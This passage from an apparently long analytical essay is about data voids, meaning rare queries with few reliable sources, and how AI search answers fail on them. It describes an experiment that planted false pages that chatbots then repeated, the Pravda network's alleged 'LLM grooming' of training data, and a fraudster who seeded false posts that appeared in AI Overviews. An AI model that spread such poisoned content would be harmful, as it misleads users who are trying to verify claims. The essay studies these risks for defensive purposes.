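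Twenty-five days later they asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about all 56 subjects. They worded each question in a neutral, an excited and a skeptical way, which gave 504 answers. In 31% of the answers, the model repeated something from the planted page, linked to it, or both. Nearly all of these answers did both.

Neither the choice of model nor the tone of the question made much difference:

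| | Planted page appeared | Warning, where the answer cited or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral questions | 31% | 16% |
| Excited questions | 34% | 25% |
| Skeptical questions | 28% | 41% |
| All questions | 31% | 27% |

Gemini included the planted page in 33% of answers, and the other two models in 30% each. Guerra and colleagues ruled out any tone or model doubling or halving the odds compared with the average, though smaller effects are possible. Skeptical questions did bring more warnings. The researchers counted any expression of doubt near the planted content as a warning, including a remark that the claim was unverified. They found warnings in 26.8% of the 149 answers that cited or used the content. In the other 109 answers, about 22% of all 504, the model repeated an invented claim without expressing doubt.

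The 31% depends heavily on how easy the researchers made it for search engines to find the pages. The most visible pages appeared in 56% of answers, the moderately visible ones in 29%, and the least visible ones never. Fifteen of the 56 pages were in the least visible group, and without them the overall rate rises to 42.3%. Real planted pages could be easier or harder to find than this mix. The estimate is also less precise than 504 answers would suggest, because there were nine answers about each void and some voids were much easier to exploit than others.

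The odds of a claim appearing also varied by type of void. They were highest for breaking news, at about 3.6 times the average, and lowest for problematic queries, at about 0.3 times. Guerra and colleagues suggest that a loaded question may trigger a model's safeguards, whereas a question about an airshow sounds innocent. This fits Golebiewski and boyd's 2019 account of which voids are easier to fix, although outdated terms did no better than average.

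The nearest equivalent to the invented 30% failure rate is the 22% of answers that repeated a false claim without a warning. That figure applies only when someone has already filled the void with a false page and a user asks about that claim. Most voids have no such page. The experiment also left out AI Overviews, and it used ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which OpenAI and Google have since replaced with newer models. Each void had only one planted page, so the rate could be higher in a campaign that used several to make a claim look independently confirmed.

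The experiment had no comparison group of well-covered subjects either. Guerra and colleagues explain that a fair comparison would have to keep the topic constant, and that planting false claims about something like vaccines would be hard to justify ethically. So their results show that models often fail in data voids, but not how much more often than on well-covered subjects.

### Chemtrails and 15-minute cities

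The Australian study of conspiracy theories in AI Overviews offers a rough comparison of that kind, between one theory that the web has covered for decades and a newer one. Kasianenko and colleagues took search terms from public forums and Google Trends, including neutral phrases and ones a believer might use, and collected the first page of Google's results for a week in January 2026.

Most of the Overviews for conspiratorial searches rejected the theory, though often by calling it misinformation without explaining further. The Overviews that presented a false claim as one side of a debate were about 15-minute cities. One of them, for the search "15 minute cities versus smart cities control", ended with a remark about "blurring the lines between convenience and surveillance". The remark accepts the premise of the search, as a writer with only the searcher's words to go on might do, though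 nothing in it is exactly false. Another Overview cited a page that linked to a book for sale by a prominent conspiracy theorist.

This is consistent with voids causing the failures. Plenty of people have debunked chemtrails, but fewer have written about "15 minute city segregation", a phrase that only believers are likely to use. However, Google also demoted the worst chemtrail results after researchers criticized it in 2015. The better Overviews could come from that intervention, from the larger number of good pages, or from both, and two conspiracy theories are too few to tell.

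### Russian propaganda in chatbots

A dispute about Russian propaganda concerns the same issue. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about a multilingual language model, reports that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get them into the training data of language models more than to reach human readers. This tactic is called "LLM grooming". In 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten leading chatbots and found that they repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their responses.

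In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller test and found little evidence of grooming. Only 5% of the responses repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) cited these figures in arguing against panic. The researchers added in an Al Jazeera opinion piece, *Is Russia really 'grooming' Western AI?*, that most of the references to those websites were there to debunk the content. The references appeared mainly in answers to questions that mainstream outlets had covered poorly. On this view, the chatbots used dubious sites because little else was available.

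The two groups asked different questions, so their figures of a third and 5% don't contradict each other. NewsGuard asked about false claims the network was known to have spread, as Lawfare describes, so its questions led straight to the network's material. Riddle, a publication about Russia, also argues that the findings are compatible, because propaganda does best on obscure subjects.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about well-covered subjects. If millions of articles had changed what the models learned in training, the network's stories should also turn up in answers on popular topics. If the models find the articles when they search, the stories should appear mostly on topics that few other sources cover, which is what Alyukov and colleagues found. Their study was small, but its evidence favors the data-void explanation.

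Someone may still be manipulating the answers, although their subtitle, which contrasts "information gaps" with "manipulation", might suggest otherwise. A data void can't supply a Kremlin talking point unless someone has published one. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes earlier research on the possibility that hostile states target data voids deliberately, in which case both explanations would be true. The distinction matters more for the remedy. The developers of TildeOpen removed the network's sites from their training data, which would help against grooming but not against a page that a model finds when it searches the web.

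Alyukov and colleagues also point out that users will encounter this material only if they ask in specific terms about an obscure topic that credible outlets have ignored. That is a good reason to think such failures are uncommon, but it isn't evidence about how bad they are.

### A man who said he played for the 49ers

In August 2026 the authorities arrested Daejon Love, 35, and Taylor Chan, 18, on charges of wire fraud and conspiracy. Prosecutors say Love met women on dating apps, posed as a San Francisco 49ers football player or a rich Swiss property investor, and introduced Chan as a financial adviser. Hong (2026) reports in *Men are larp-ing as NFL players to score dates and cash* that 26 identified victims lost about $1.3 million to investments that didn't exist. The 49ers and the National Football League told investigators they had never employed Love.

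Some of the women became suspicious and looked Love up. According to the FBI affidavit quoted in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026), his false social media posts led search engines and AI to state "occasionally" that he was a real 49ers player. Love also posted screenshots of a Google AI Overview that described him as a wide receiver for the team.

Cohen (2026) reports in *How AI search aided scam from phony NFL player, fake financial advisor* that investigators searched for Love's name in January 2026 and sometimes got the same false result that the screenshots showed. The screenshots alone would be poor evidence, because they came from a man accused of fraud and Google says that many of the strange Overviews people shared in 2024 were fake. The affidavit groups search engines and AI together, so it isn't clear how often the error came from an Overview.

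Unlike the question about rocks, this one had a reliable source. When investigators searched for Love's name together with "49ers", the results included the team's official roster, among his own social media profiles, and anyone who opened it could have seen that his name was missing. But a roster lists only the people on the team, and nobody writes a web page to say that a private individual has never played professional football. A false claim about an obscure person can therefore be the only direct answer on the web. To reject it, a model has to detect that the person's name is missing from a page that would include it if the claim were true.

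Jason Friedman, whose company scores financial advisers on their visibility in AI search, told Cohen that these systems treat consistency as a sign of legitimacy: "three flimsy fake signals go in, and one authoritative-sounding sentence comes out." Friedman has a business interest in the subject, but he fairly describes what seems to have happened.

It is much harder to say how much harm the AI answers did. The alleged scheme began in February 2022, more than two years before Google brought Overviews to all its American users, so it evidently worked without them. The identified victims lost an average of about $50,000 each, but the published accounts don't show how many of them searched for Love, what they saw, or who sent money afterwards. Probably very few people googled him before the arrest, but some of those who did were trying to find out whether they could trust him.

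## Who asks the rare queries

The women who looked up Daejon Love made rare searches because their situation was rare. An average error rate can count such searches correctly, but it doesn't show who makes them.

In the invented example of a system that answers a billion queries a day, void queries produce 300,000 bad answers a day, or about 110 million a year. If the system has a billion users who all ask void queries equally often, each user gets one of these bad answers about once every nine years. If instead 1% of users ask 80% of the void queries, each of them gets almost nine a year, and everyone else gets one about every 45 years. The accuracy score is the same in both cases. The expected harm is also the same, unless the people who ask most of the void queries would be harmed more by a bad answer, which would raise the covariance between failure rate and severity.

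Three main explanations have been given for why people type queries that lead to poor material. They may want support for an existing belief, may have picked up the phrase from someone who wanted people to search for it, or may search poorly. All three can be true of one search. But the failures mostly affect committed people if belief is the main cause, and people who are trying to check something and don't know how if the main cause is poor search skill.

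### Five experiments on checking the news

The most detailed evidence about skill comes from *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023). Media-literacy guides often recommend searching online when a story looks doubtful, and the researchers tested whether this helps in five experiments in the United States.

Each day the researchers took the most popular new article from each of five groups of news sites, two mainstream and three low-quality. They usually sent the articles to participants within two or three days of publication. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and the researchers used their most common verdict to classify each article as either true or false/misleading. Some participants judged an article without being told to search. Others first had to look for evidence about its main claim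 from another source.

| Experiment | Dates | Comparison | Rise in "true" ratings for false articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nov 2019 to Jan 2020 | Separate groups | 5.7 points |
| 2 | Nov 2019 to Feb 2020 | Same people before and after searching | 7.1 points |
| 3 | Mar to Apr 2020 | As in 2, with the same articles months later | 6.6 points |
| 4 | May to June 2020 | As in 2, with COVID-19 articles | 6.7 points |
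| 5 | July to Nov 2021 | Separate groups, with search results recorded | 10.7 points |

Searching made people more likely to believe false articles in every experiment. In the first, people believed false articles about 36% of the time instead of 30%, a relative increase of 19%. In the second, 17.6% of the people who had correctly rated an article as false changed their answer to true after searching, while 5.8% of those who had believed it changed to false.

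The third experiment is perhaps the most surprising, because the effect was about as large as before even though fact-checkers and reporters had had months to publish corrections. Participants in the second, third and fourth experiments answered twice, so reconsidering their first answers could explain part of the change. It can't explain the effect in the first and fifth experiments, which compared separate groups.

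These are small effects on individuals. Most people's judgments didn't change, and in the first experiment the shift on a seven-point belief scale could have been chance. Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, by 7.2 percentage points in the first experiment and 15 in the fifth, but it made no clear difference for true articles about COVID-19. The gain was larger for true stories from low-quality sites than for those from mainstream sites, which most people already believed. So the experiments don't show that searching makes people worse informed overall, which depends on how many of the stories they check are false.

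In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded what Google returned. Among people searching about a false article, 38% saw at least one site that NewsGuard rated as unreliable, compared with 15% of those searching about a true one. People who saw mostly good results were no more likely to believe a false article than people who hadn't searched. The increase in belief came from those who saw poor results.

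This fits the data-void explanation but doesn't prove it, as Aslett and colleagues acknowledge. They randomly assigned people to search, but they couldn't randomize the quality of the results, which depended on what each person typed. People who type queries that bring up bad pages may also be more inclined to believe what they read.

Research on the search engine manipulation effect covers part of this gap because it assigns results at random. The effect is a shift in undecided people's opinions caused by a biased ranking, and the early experiments were about elections. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, tested three other subjects: artificial intelligence, fracking, and whether people are born gay. They recruited 1,137 Americans who had no strong opinion on the subject and gave them up to 15 minutes with a mock search engine.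 The engine offered everyone real web pages in an order that favored one side, the other side or neither.

The number of people who chose the favored side rose by 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8%. In the experiment on artificial intelligence, it rose from 124 to 155 of the 246 people who saw a biased ranking, or by about 13 percentage points. Robert Epstein led both this replication and the original work, so the replication was not independent. The data date from March 2016.

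The experiments don't show who asks rare queries, because Epstein and Li chose the subjects, but they are relevant to how much harm a failure does. The experiments tested only undecided people, and a bad answer probably changes less for someone who already believes it. If so, a failure does more harm when it reaches a person who has just heard of a subject than when it reaches a believer.

### Copied headlines

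About 9% of the queries in the fifth experiment were the exact headline or web address of the false article. Of these, 77% returned at least one unreliable site in the top ten results, compared with 21% of the other queries. Part of the difference arises because a search for a headline tends to find the article itself, but when the researchers excluded the original article, the figures were still 57% and 18%.

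At the rates of 77% and 21%, copied queries account for only about a quarter of the searches that returned an unreliable site. The rest used queries that people had worded at least partly themselves.

One article, for example, claimed that COVID-19 lockdowns and vaccine mandates could cause widespread hunger, and its headline used the phrase "engineered famine". Of the queries that contained that phrase, 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of those that contained "famine" without "engineered" before it did. Many reliable outlets write about famine but have little reason to call one engineered. A person could therefore write an original query and still reach a data void by borrowing one word from the article.

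A Google spokesperson told Vice it wasn't surprising that people who search for something specific, like a headline, find it and similar items. That is a reasonable defense when someone wants to reread the article, but the participants wanted to know whether it was true. A search engine can't easily distinguish these purposes when the search terms are the same.

People with better digital literacy copied less. A one-standard-deviation increase was associated with a drop of 3.4 percentage points in the chance of copying, which is large given the 9% average. People with lower digital literacy also tended to see more unreliable sites.

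The link with ideology was weaker. When an article's slant was one standard deviation closer to a person's politics, the chance of seeing an unreliable site rose by 3.7 percentage points. A difference at least that large would turn up about 8% of the time if there were no real link. Poor results also didn't have a clearly different effect on people whose politics matched the article. This favors the skill explanation only slightly, because a sample of 501 judgments could easily miss a moderate effect of ideology.

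The sample may also be missing the least skilled searchers, who matter most here. In the fifth experiment, 62% of the people who began in the searching group dropped out, compared with 20% of the others, probably because their extension was more trouble to use and made them wait five seconds on each results page. The researchers obtained search results for about three quarters of the searching group's judgments, and the people whose results they obtained reported higher digital literacy than the rest.

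It was also hard to establish which articles were false. The fact-checkers' agreement scored 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they had disagreed about some of the "false" articles that people came to believe. The search effect was weaker for the articles they agreed about most.

Danaë Metaxa, who comments on the research in Scientific American's *How Search Engines Boost Misinformation*, objects that the set-up doesn't capture people's natural behavior. People ordinarily come across a story about an engineered famine because of what they read and whom they follow, but the researchers chose the articles themselves. Their results show who searches badly after seeing a false story, but people's beliefs could still determine who sees it, and so who searches for it.

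### People who go looking for it

Studies of everyday browsing restore that step, and they suggest that belief matters more. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) recruited volunteers during the 2018 and 2020 American elections for *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*. With the volunteers' consent, a browser extension saved the Google results they were shown. The researchers also collected data on which results the volunteers followed and which websites they visited, through Google or otherwise.

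The researchers scored news sites from −1, for sites that only Democrats shared on Twitter, to 1, for sites that only Republicans shared. The gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats was smaller in the news Google showed them than in the news they chose to visit. In 2018 the gap was 0.06 in the news Google showed them, 0.11 in the links they followed from Google, and 0.21 in all the news they visited. In 2020 the gaps were 0.04, 0.10 and 0.13.

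Unreliable news appeared on 2.1% of the average participant's Google result pages in 2018 and 0.7% in 2020. In both years strong Republicans visited more of it than independents did, but Google hadn't shown them more once the researchers controlled for demographics and search queries. In *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to*, the version published in *Nature*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2023) concluded that the main cause was users' choices, not Google's algorithm.

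This doesn't conflict with the five experiments. Unreliable sites can appear on 1% or 2% of all result pages and still appear in 38% of cases where somebody is checking a false story, because people rarely check false stories. Users also choose what to type. If two people see different results because they typed different words, Google isn't trapping either of them in a bubble, but that doesn't explain why they typed those words. They might have done it out of conviction or pasted a headline.

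The study also measured how concentrated unreliable news was among participants. In 2020, only 7% of participants accounted for 90% of the unreliable links followed from Google, but 25% accounted for 90% of the result pages on which such links appeared. Evidently, many people who saw an unreliable link didn't follow it. People have much less chance to ignore a bad page when an AI answer summarizes it, because they take in its content by reading the summary. If so, the wider group is the better guide to who would be affected by AI answers.

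The sample was a few hundred people who agreed to let researchers watch them browse only on desktop computers. The researchers rated whole websites rather than individual pages, so they would have missed a false story on a good site.

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on social media in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* and found even stronger concentration. During the 2016 American election, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites. On YouTube in the second half of 2020, 6.3% of users accounted for about 80% of exposure to extremist channels. From 2016 to 2019, less than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of the vaccine-skeptical content that one study tracked. Average exposure was low, and the heavy consumers were mostly people with strong motives to seek out the material. On YouTube, many of them followed links from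 other sites or subscribed to the channels.

They conclude that platforms and researchers should measure exposure at the extremes, where consumption is highest and real harm most likely, instead of reporting what the typical user sees. This is close to the case for looking beyond average accuracy, but their tail is made up of people, while the long tail of search is made up of queries, and heavy users don't always make rare queries. A committed conspiracy theorist may spend hours on phrases that a hundred thousand other people also search for, so a test of rare queries would miss much of what that person sees. A woman who checks one boyfriend's name makes a very rare query once in her life, so a test of heavy users would miss her altogether.

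The explanation based on belief also fits social media better than search, because a feed depends on the accounts and channels people have picked over months, while someone can type a strange phrase into Google on a whim, out of worry or because a friend mentioned it. Whether people who seek out bad material have a weaker complaint when they get it is an ethical question that can't be answered by any of these measurements.

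### Exact phrases and search directives

It is often hard to tell whether people chose a search or were steered to it. The sociologist Francesca Tripodi spent eight months among Republicans in two Virginia cities, according to Columbia Journalism Review, attending meetings of a women's group and a college club and interviewing their members. Her *Searching for Alternative Facts* describes a habit she calls scriptural inference. Members had learned in Bible study to read a passage closely and compare it with other texts, and they did the same with speeches and the Constitution. They often found that news reports didn't match the original. To check a report, they typed exact phrases into Google, which they regarded as neutral. Few if any understood how Google picks its results.

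The people Tripodi interviewed typed exact phrases as part of a careful method, which complicates the idea that people do this because they lack skill. All but one had a college degree or were working toward one, and some followed news from both sides. One student listened to the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro and also to a podcast by former aides to President Obama. But a careful reader may still not know that a small change in wording can bring up a different set of sites. Digital literacy has more to do with knowing this than with education. Tripodi's work covers two conservative groups, so it can't show whether liberals do the same.

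Tripodi's best example of steering is the phrase "collusion delusion". When she typed "Russia collusion" into Google, the first suggested next word was "delusion". She points out in the Benton Institute's *How 'Googling it' can send conservatives down secret rabbit holes* that nobody in the mainstream media had used the phrase, but the television host Tucker Carlson had. Viewers who searched for it were checking something for themselves using a broadcaster's words.

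Some posts explicitly steer people to particular searches. Robertson, Dunphy and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Search Directives on Social Media*, counted any content that could prompt a search as a search directive. A post can link straight to a page of results, tell readers what to type, or show the search terms in a picture or video. For someone who wants to mislead people, a directive has advantages over a link to the bad page because readers feel that they found the material on their own and moderators have no suspicious link to remove.

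The researchers collected 3.9 million links to search results posted on Twitter over 16 years. Many were harmless. The most common query was about voting in the American Music Awards, and the most active account was a program that posted the songs playing on a radio station. In January 2022 the US president told people to google "COVID test near me". Appeals to "do your own research" are similarly mixed. *What does it mean to "do your own research?"* (Chinn, Hasell and Shao, 2026), an analysis of posts about reproductive health, food and vaccines, found that these appeals promote claims ranging from expert-recommended treatments to conspiracy theories.

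Some less innocent posts told people to look up ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, together with cancer, often on the website of the National Institutes of Health. When the researchers searched Google for the two words in quotation marks, a featured snippet at the top suggested that the drug could cure cancer, which nobody had yet tested in humans. The earliest such post they found was from May 2021 and the earliest fact-check was from February 2023, so for almost two years people who followed the advice may have found little to contradict it.

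On a single day in April 2023, 98 accounts in another campaign posted 2,657 replies containing a link that looked like a DuckDuckGo search. The people who clicked it had not chosen the query. The link contained a command that skipped the results and opened a YouTube video promoting a cryptocurrency scam.

Commands of this kind can also bypass a search engine's warnings. In their study of Google's banners, Robertson and colleagues found that the banner for low-quality results never appeared on queries that used a command to restrict the search, for instance to a single website. One such query was for "covid vaccine detox" on a site with a quality score of zero.

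The directives study doesn't measure how often people follow the advice, so it can't show what share of void searches begin this way. But a successful directive would turn a query that hardly anyone made into one that thousands of people make in the same week, most of them followers of the same few accounts. The failures then wouldn't be random, but they wouldn't result from long-held beliefs either, since a person can follow an account for its cryptocurrency tips and know nothing about the scam.

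### Slanted questions without a motive

People's beliefs can also affect what they search for when they aren't trying to confirm those beliefs. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, asked 768 people for their views on six subjects, including caffeine, nuclear energy and bitcoin, and then asked what they would type into Google to learn more. An assistant who didn't know the hypothesis rated which way each query leaned.

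Most queries didn't lean either way. The share that did ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of the coronavirus. People's queries had a slight tendency to lean toward their beliefs, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.24. When another 713 people picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34, so even then beliefs explained only about 12% of the variation in how the queries leaned.

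Only 8% of the people in the food study said they had worded their query to confirm what they believed, and without them the correlation was still 0.31. People don't always know or admit their motives, so the true share may be higher. But if most people who word queries to fit their beliefs do so unintentionally, "people seek out what they already believe" overstates what happens in ordinary searching. Someone who suspects that coffee is bad for the heart asks about the risks of coffee, as almost anyone would.

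The wording then affects what people conclude. Leung and Urminsky randomly told participants to search for one side or the other, such as "caffeine health benefits" or "caffeine health risks", and their opinions afterwards differed in the expected direction on all six subjects. In a laboratory in the Netherlands, 52% of students who searched for the benefits of caffeine chose a caffeinated energy drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who searched for the risks. In a small study of 130 people, a second search didn't weaken the link between their beliefs before and after.

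Thousands of pages discuss caffeine, so none of this evidence is about data voids. The researchers found that about a quarter of the most common Google queries on caffeine were slanted too. A one-sided question about such a well-covered subject returns one side of a real debate, but on an obscure subject, such as "engineered famine", it may return pages by the only people who have ever written about it. The same mild and mostly innocent slant could therefore do much more damage in a void, though the caffeine experiments can't show how much more.

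### Rare by circumstance

People often could not have typed a better query, contrary to the assumption behind the accounts based on belief, steering and skill. Somebody with an unusual illness, a relative in a very small town or doubts about a new boyfriend may word the question perfectly and still find nothing reliable.

Speakers of languages with little web content have this problem with ordinary questions. In a language with two million speakers, for example, many people might want to know whether a common painkiller is safe in pregnancy. In English, this is among the best-covered health questions. But the version in their language is rare in the traffic of a system with a billion users, and the pages that answer it may be few and poor. A failure there would affect a whole community, regardless of what its members believed or how well they searched.

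Budak and colleagues think online misinformation may do more harm outside the United States and Western Europe, where there is much less research. They point out that as of 2021 Facebook offered its service in 110 languages but had people reviewing content in only 70, and that software for detecting harmful text tends to work less well in languages with less data. In 2020, just 13% of the hours Facebook spent finding, labeling and removing false or misleading content went to material from outside the United States. These figures are several years old and describe social media moderation, so they are only indirect evidence about AI answers. The experiments on searching don't fill the gap, because they recruited mainly Americans searching in English.

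### From search results to AI answers

In one of Leung and Urminsky's two studies that used AI answers, 774 people read an answer from the old GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT to a question that leaned one way or the other. The answers mentioned the opposing view, but people's opinions still moved toward the question's slant, by about half a standard deviation on gas prices, crime and nuclear energy. With Google results, the shift had been about the same for gas prices, smaller for crime and much larger for nuclear energy.

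In the other, 793 people typed their own question about age and mental ability into a chatbot. Half got an answer designed to be narrowly relevant, and half got one designed to cover several perspectives. Those who got the broader answers ended up with a more positive view of how mental abilities change with age, and they rated the answers as no less useful or relevant. A developer may therefore be able to counteract a slanted question without annoying the person who asked it, at least when there is more than one side to report.

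These studies show that slanted questions can affect what people believe after reading an AI answer. They don't test whether people with certain beliefs or weaker search skills are more likely to get an answer drawn from a data void. Aslett and colleagues tested that kind of link for ordinary Google results in 2021, but it might be weaker or stronger for AI answers.

This effect would be weaker if the model reworded the question before searching. Given the headline about an engineered famine, a model might search for news about food shortages instead, which would undo the damage done by copying the headline. The people with the poorest search skills would then gain the most. Better models might also notice that a phrase comes from only one kind of site.

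The effect of a question's wording on the answer would be stronger if people tell a chatbot more of their own assumptions than they would type into a search box. A long question can include the false claim, the reason for believing it and the name of the person who made it. In the planted-page experiment by Guerra and colleagues, skeptical questions brought the most warnings, so people who already doubt a claim may be the most likely to be warned about it. But the researchers wrote those questions, and real users may word theirs quite differently.

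Companies that run chatbots could measure this from their logs. They could take a random sample of users, find the questions for which the model's search returned few reliable pages, and work out how many people account for 90% of them, as Robertson and colleagues did for unreliable links. They could also check how many of those questions repeat a headline or phrase that was circulating on social media that week. A short survey of the same users, with their consent, would show whether digital literacy or prior belief better predicts who asks these questions. People who ask one such question and never return would be the hardest to study, because companies couldn't tell from the logs whether they stopped using the chatbot or acted on what it told them.

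## What a test with few or no failures proves

Companies can also estimate how often their systems fail by checking the answers to a random sample of queries from their logs. If failures are rare, the sample may contain none. Surgeons had a similar problem in the 1990s, when some reported keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that a complication they hadn't seen could still happen, and recommended a simple formula for how large the risk might be.

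### The rule of three

Suppose a system gives bad answers to a share p of all searches, and a tester checks n answers chosen at random. Each answer is good with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n are good is (1 − p)^n. By convention, testers rule out any failure rate that would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the solution to

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

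Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. A tester who finds no failures in 300 answers can rule out rates above 1%. To support a claim of at most one failure in a million, the tester needs about 3 million answers without a failure. One or two failures don't refute the claim, but they raise the number of answers required:

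| Claimed failure rate | Answers needed if none fail | If one fails | If two fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |
| 1 in 7 million | 21 million | 33 million | 44 million |

The upper bound is often much higher than the true rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives an example in which radiologists replace an injected dye that causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. The first 167 patients to get the new dye have no reactions. By the rule of three, the risk could still be as high as 1.8%, or 12 times that of the old dye. The bound would be lower if the radiologists had expected the two dyes to be about equally risky, and had been 95% sure that the new one's risk was below 0.75%. Combining that belief with the results from the 167 patients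 gives an upper bound of 0.11% and a best estimate of 0.022%.

A company that has built many similar systems may have good grounds for such a belief. But most of its confidence then comes from the belief, and outsiders who don't share it can rely only on the test.

Using the upper bound as an estimate can also understate a danger, even though it seems cautious. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening program for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder was about 2% using the rule's upper bound as the test's false-positive rate, but about 5% using the researchers' best estimate of that rate.

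### One violation in 7 million queries

In a May 2024 post, Google reported policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview. To support that rate with a random sample, Google would have needed to check at least 21 million such queries, and more if the sample contained any violations. The post doesn't mention a review of that size. If Google instead divided the violations it happened to find by all the unique queries that produced an Overview, the true rate could be much higher.

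After a drug goes on sale, doctors and patients can report side effects, but many don't. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, explains that regulators tell companies in official guidance not to use these voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is. If the side effect never appeared in the trials, companies should apply the rule of three to the number of trial patients, even though this may make the side effect look more common than it is. When a trial reports no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

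The formula can account for failures that checkers miss. If checkers notice only a share d of the failures, a test of n answers in which they notice none gives an upper bound of 3/(d × n) on the failure rate. Similarly, if Google noticed one violation in a hundred, a reported rate of one in 7 million would mean a true rate of one in 70,000. The one in a hundred is hypothetical, and Google's post doesn't give the actual share.

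### One expected failure

If a system answers N queries with a failure rate of p, the expected number of failures is p × N. The chance of at least one failure is a different quantity:

1 − (1 − p)^N

The expected number of failures is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) treats both as equal to one in its example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. The expected number is one a day, but if failures are independent, the chance of at least one is about 63%. About 37% of days have none, another 37% have exactly one, and the rest have two or more. The two quantities are close only when the expected number is much smaller than one.

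At a billion queries a day, the chance of at least one failure isn't very useful. A system that fails once in a million queries produces about 1,000 bad answers a day, and one that fails once in 10 million produces about 100, but both are practically certain to produce at least one. That probability is better suited to aircraft, where a single failure can kill everyone on board. For query answering, the expected number of failures is usually more informative, especially when combined with their severity.

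The expected number is also still correct when failures aren't independent. Suppose a planted web page causes a thousand bad answers on one day in every thousand, and there are no other failures. The expected number is one bad answer a day, but the chance of any failure on a given day is only 0.1%.

### Samples with no void queries

In the invented example of a billion answers a day, void queries made up 0.1% of traffic and failed 30% of the time, and those failures caused about 86% of the harm. A random sample of 1,000 queries has a 37% chance of containing no void queries and a 74% chance of containing no void-query failures. When it contains none of these failures, the tester would typically find about five bad answers, all to ordinary queries, and might reasonably conclude that the system's failures were mild.

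A sample of 10,000 contains about ten void queries, and about three of those fail. Those failures would alert the tester to a problem, but three failures in ten are compatible with any failure rate from about 7% to 65%.

Even a very large test with no failures gives limited assurance about void queries. Drug-safety specialists apply the rule of three separately to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age, and testers can do the same with queries. Of 3 million random queries, only about 3,000 are void queries. If none of the 3 million answers failed, the test would support an upper limit on the failure rate of one in a million overall, but only one in a thousand for void queries.

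Testers can solve much of this problem with stratified sampling. They divide the queries into groups, called strata, test each group separately, and weight the results by each group's share of traffic. Suppose they check 1,000 ordinary queries and 1,000 void queries, and find 5 and 300 failures. Then:

failure rate = 0.999 × 0.005 + 0.001 × 0.3 ≈ 0.0053

harm per answer = 0.999 × 0.005 × 1 + 0.001 × 0.3 × 100 ≈ 0.035

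The second line uses the example's severities of 1 and 100. Both results match the true figures in the example. A simple random sample would need about 1.4 million queries to measure the harm from void failures as precisely as these 1,000 void queries do.

This works only if testers can recognize a void query and know what share of traffic such queries make up. If the testers put the share at 0.1% and it were really 0.3%, void queries would do three times as much harm as estimated. An error of that size is quite possible, given how many low-quality voids Google's banners missed. A company with a good classifier can easily measure the share by running the classifier on millions of logged queries, without checking any answers.

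The void queries that the classifier misses end up in the ordinary group, where a modest random sample will probably miss them too. These could include some of the most misleading ones, such as the question about eating rocks.

### Queries and facts that appear only once

Any practical test leaves out most of the different queries people could ask. The missing mass is the chance that the next query isn't already in the sample. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate it, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of queries that appear exactly once in the sample, divided by the size of the sample.

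Suppose a sample of 20 searches contains "weather" six times, "YouTube" five times, "news" three times, "maps" twice, and four other queries once each. The estimated missing mass is 4/20, or 20%. A search picked at random from the sample has a 4/20 chance of matching none of the other 19, because only four queries appeared once. The next search has almost the same chance of being new. An estimate from 20 searches is very rough, but its error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size.

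Google says 15% of its daily searches are new, which is in effect the missing mass of its whole search history. A test sample drawn from that history must have a larger missing mass. The rule of three still holds if the tester draws the sample at random from real traffic, because it then covers unseen queries too.

The missing mass more directly affects what a language model can learn. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) applied the Good–Turing estimate to facts in training data that nobody can work out from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. If half of the lunches in the training data appear only once, about half of the lunches in new text will be ones the model has never seen.

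A base model, which has only been through the first stage of training, learns to predict text. If its probabilities are accurate, it should assign about half of its probability to lunches it hasn't seen. It can't tell which of these are real, and vastly more are false than true, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements. As a result, about half of the lunches the model describes are made up.

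Kalai and Vempala proved that, in their simplest case, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

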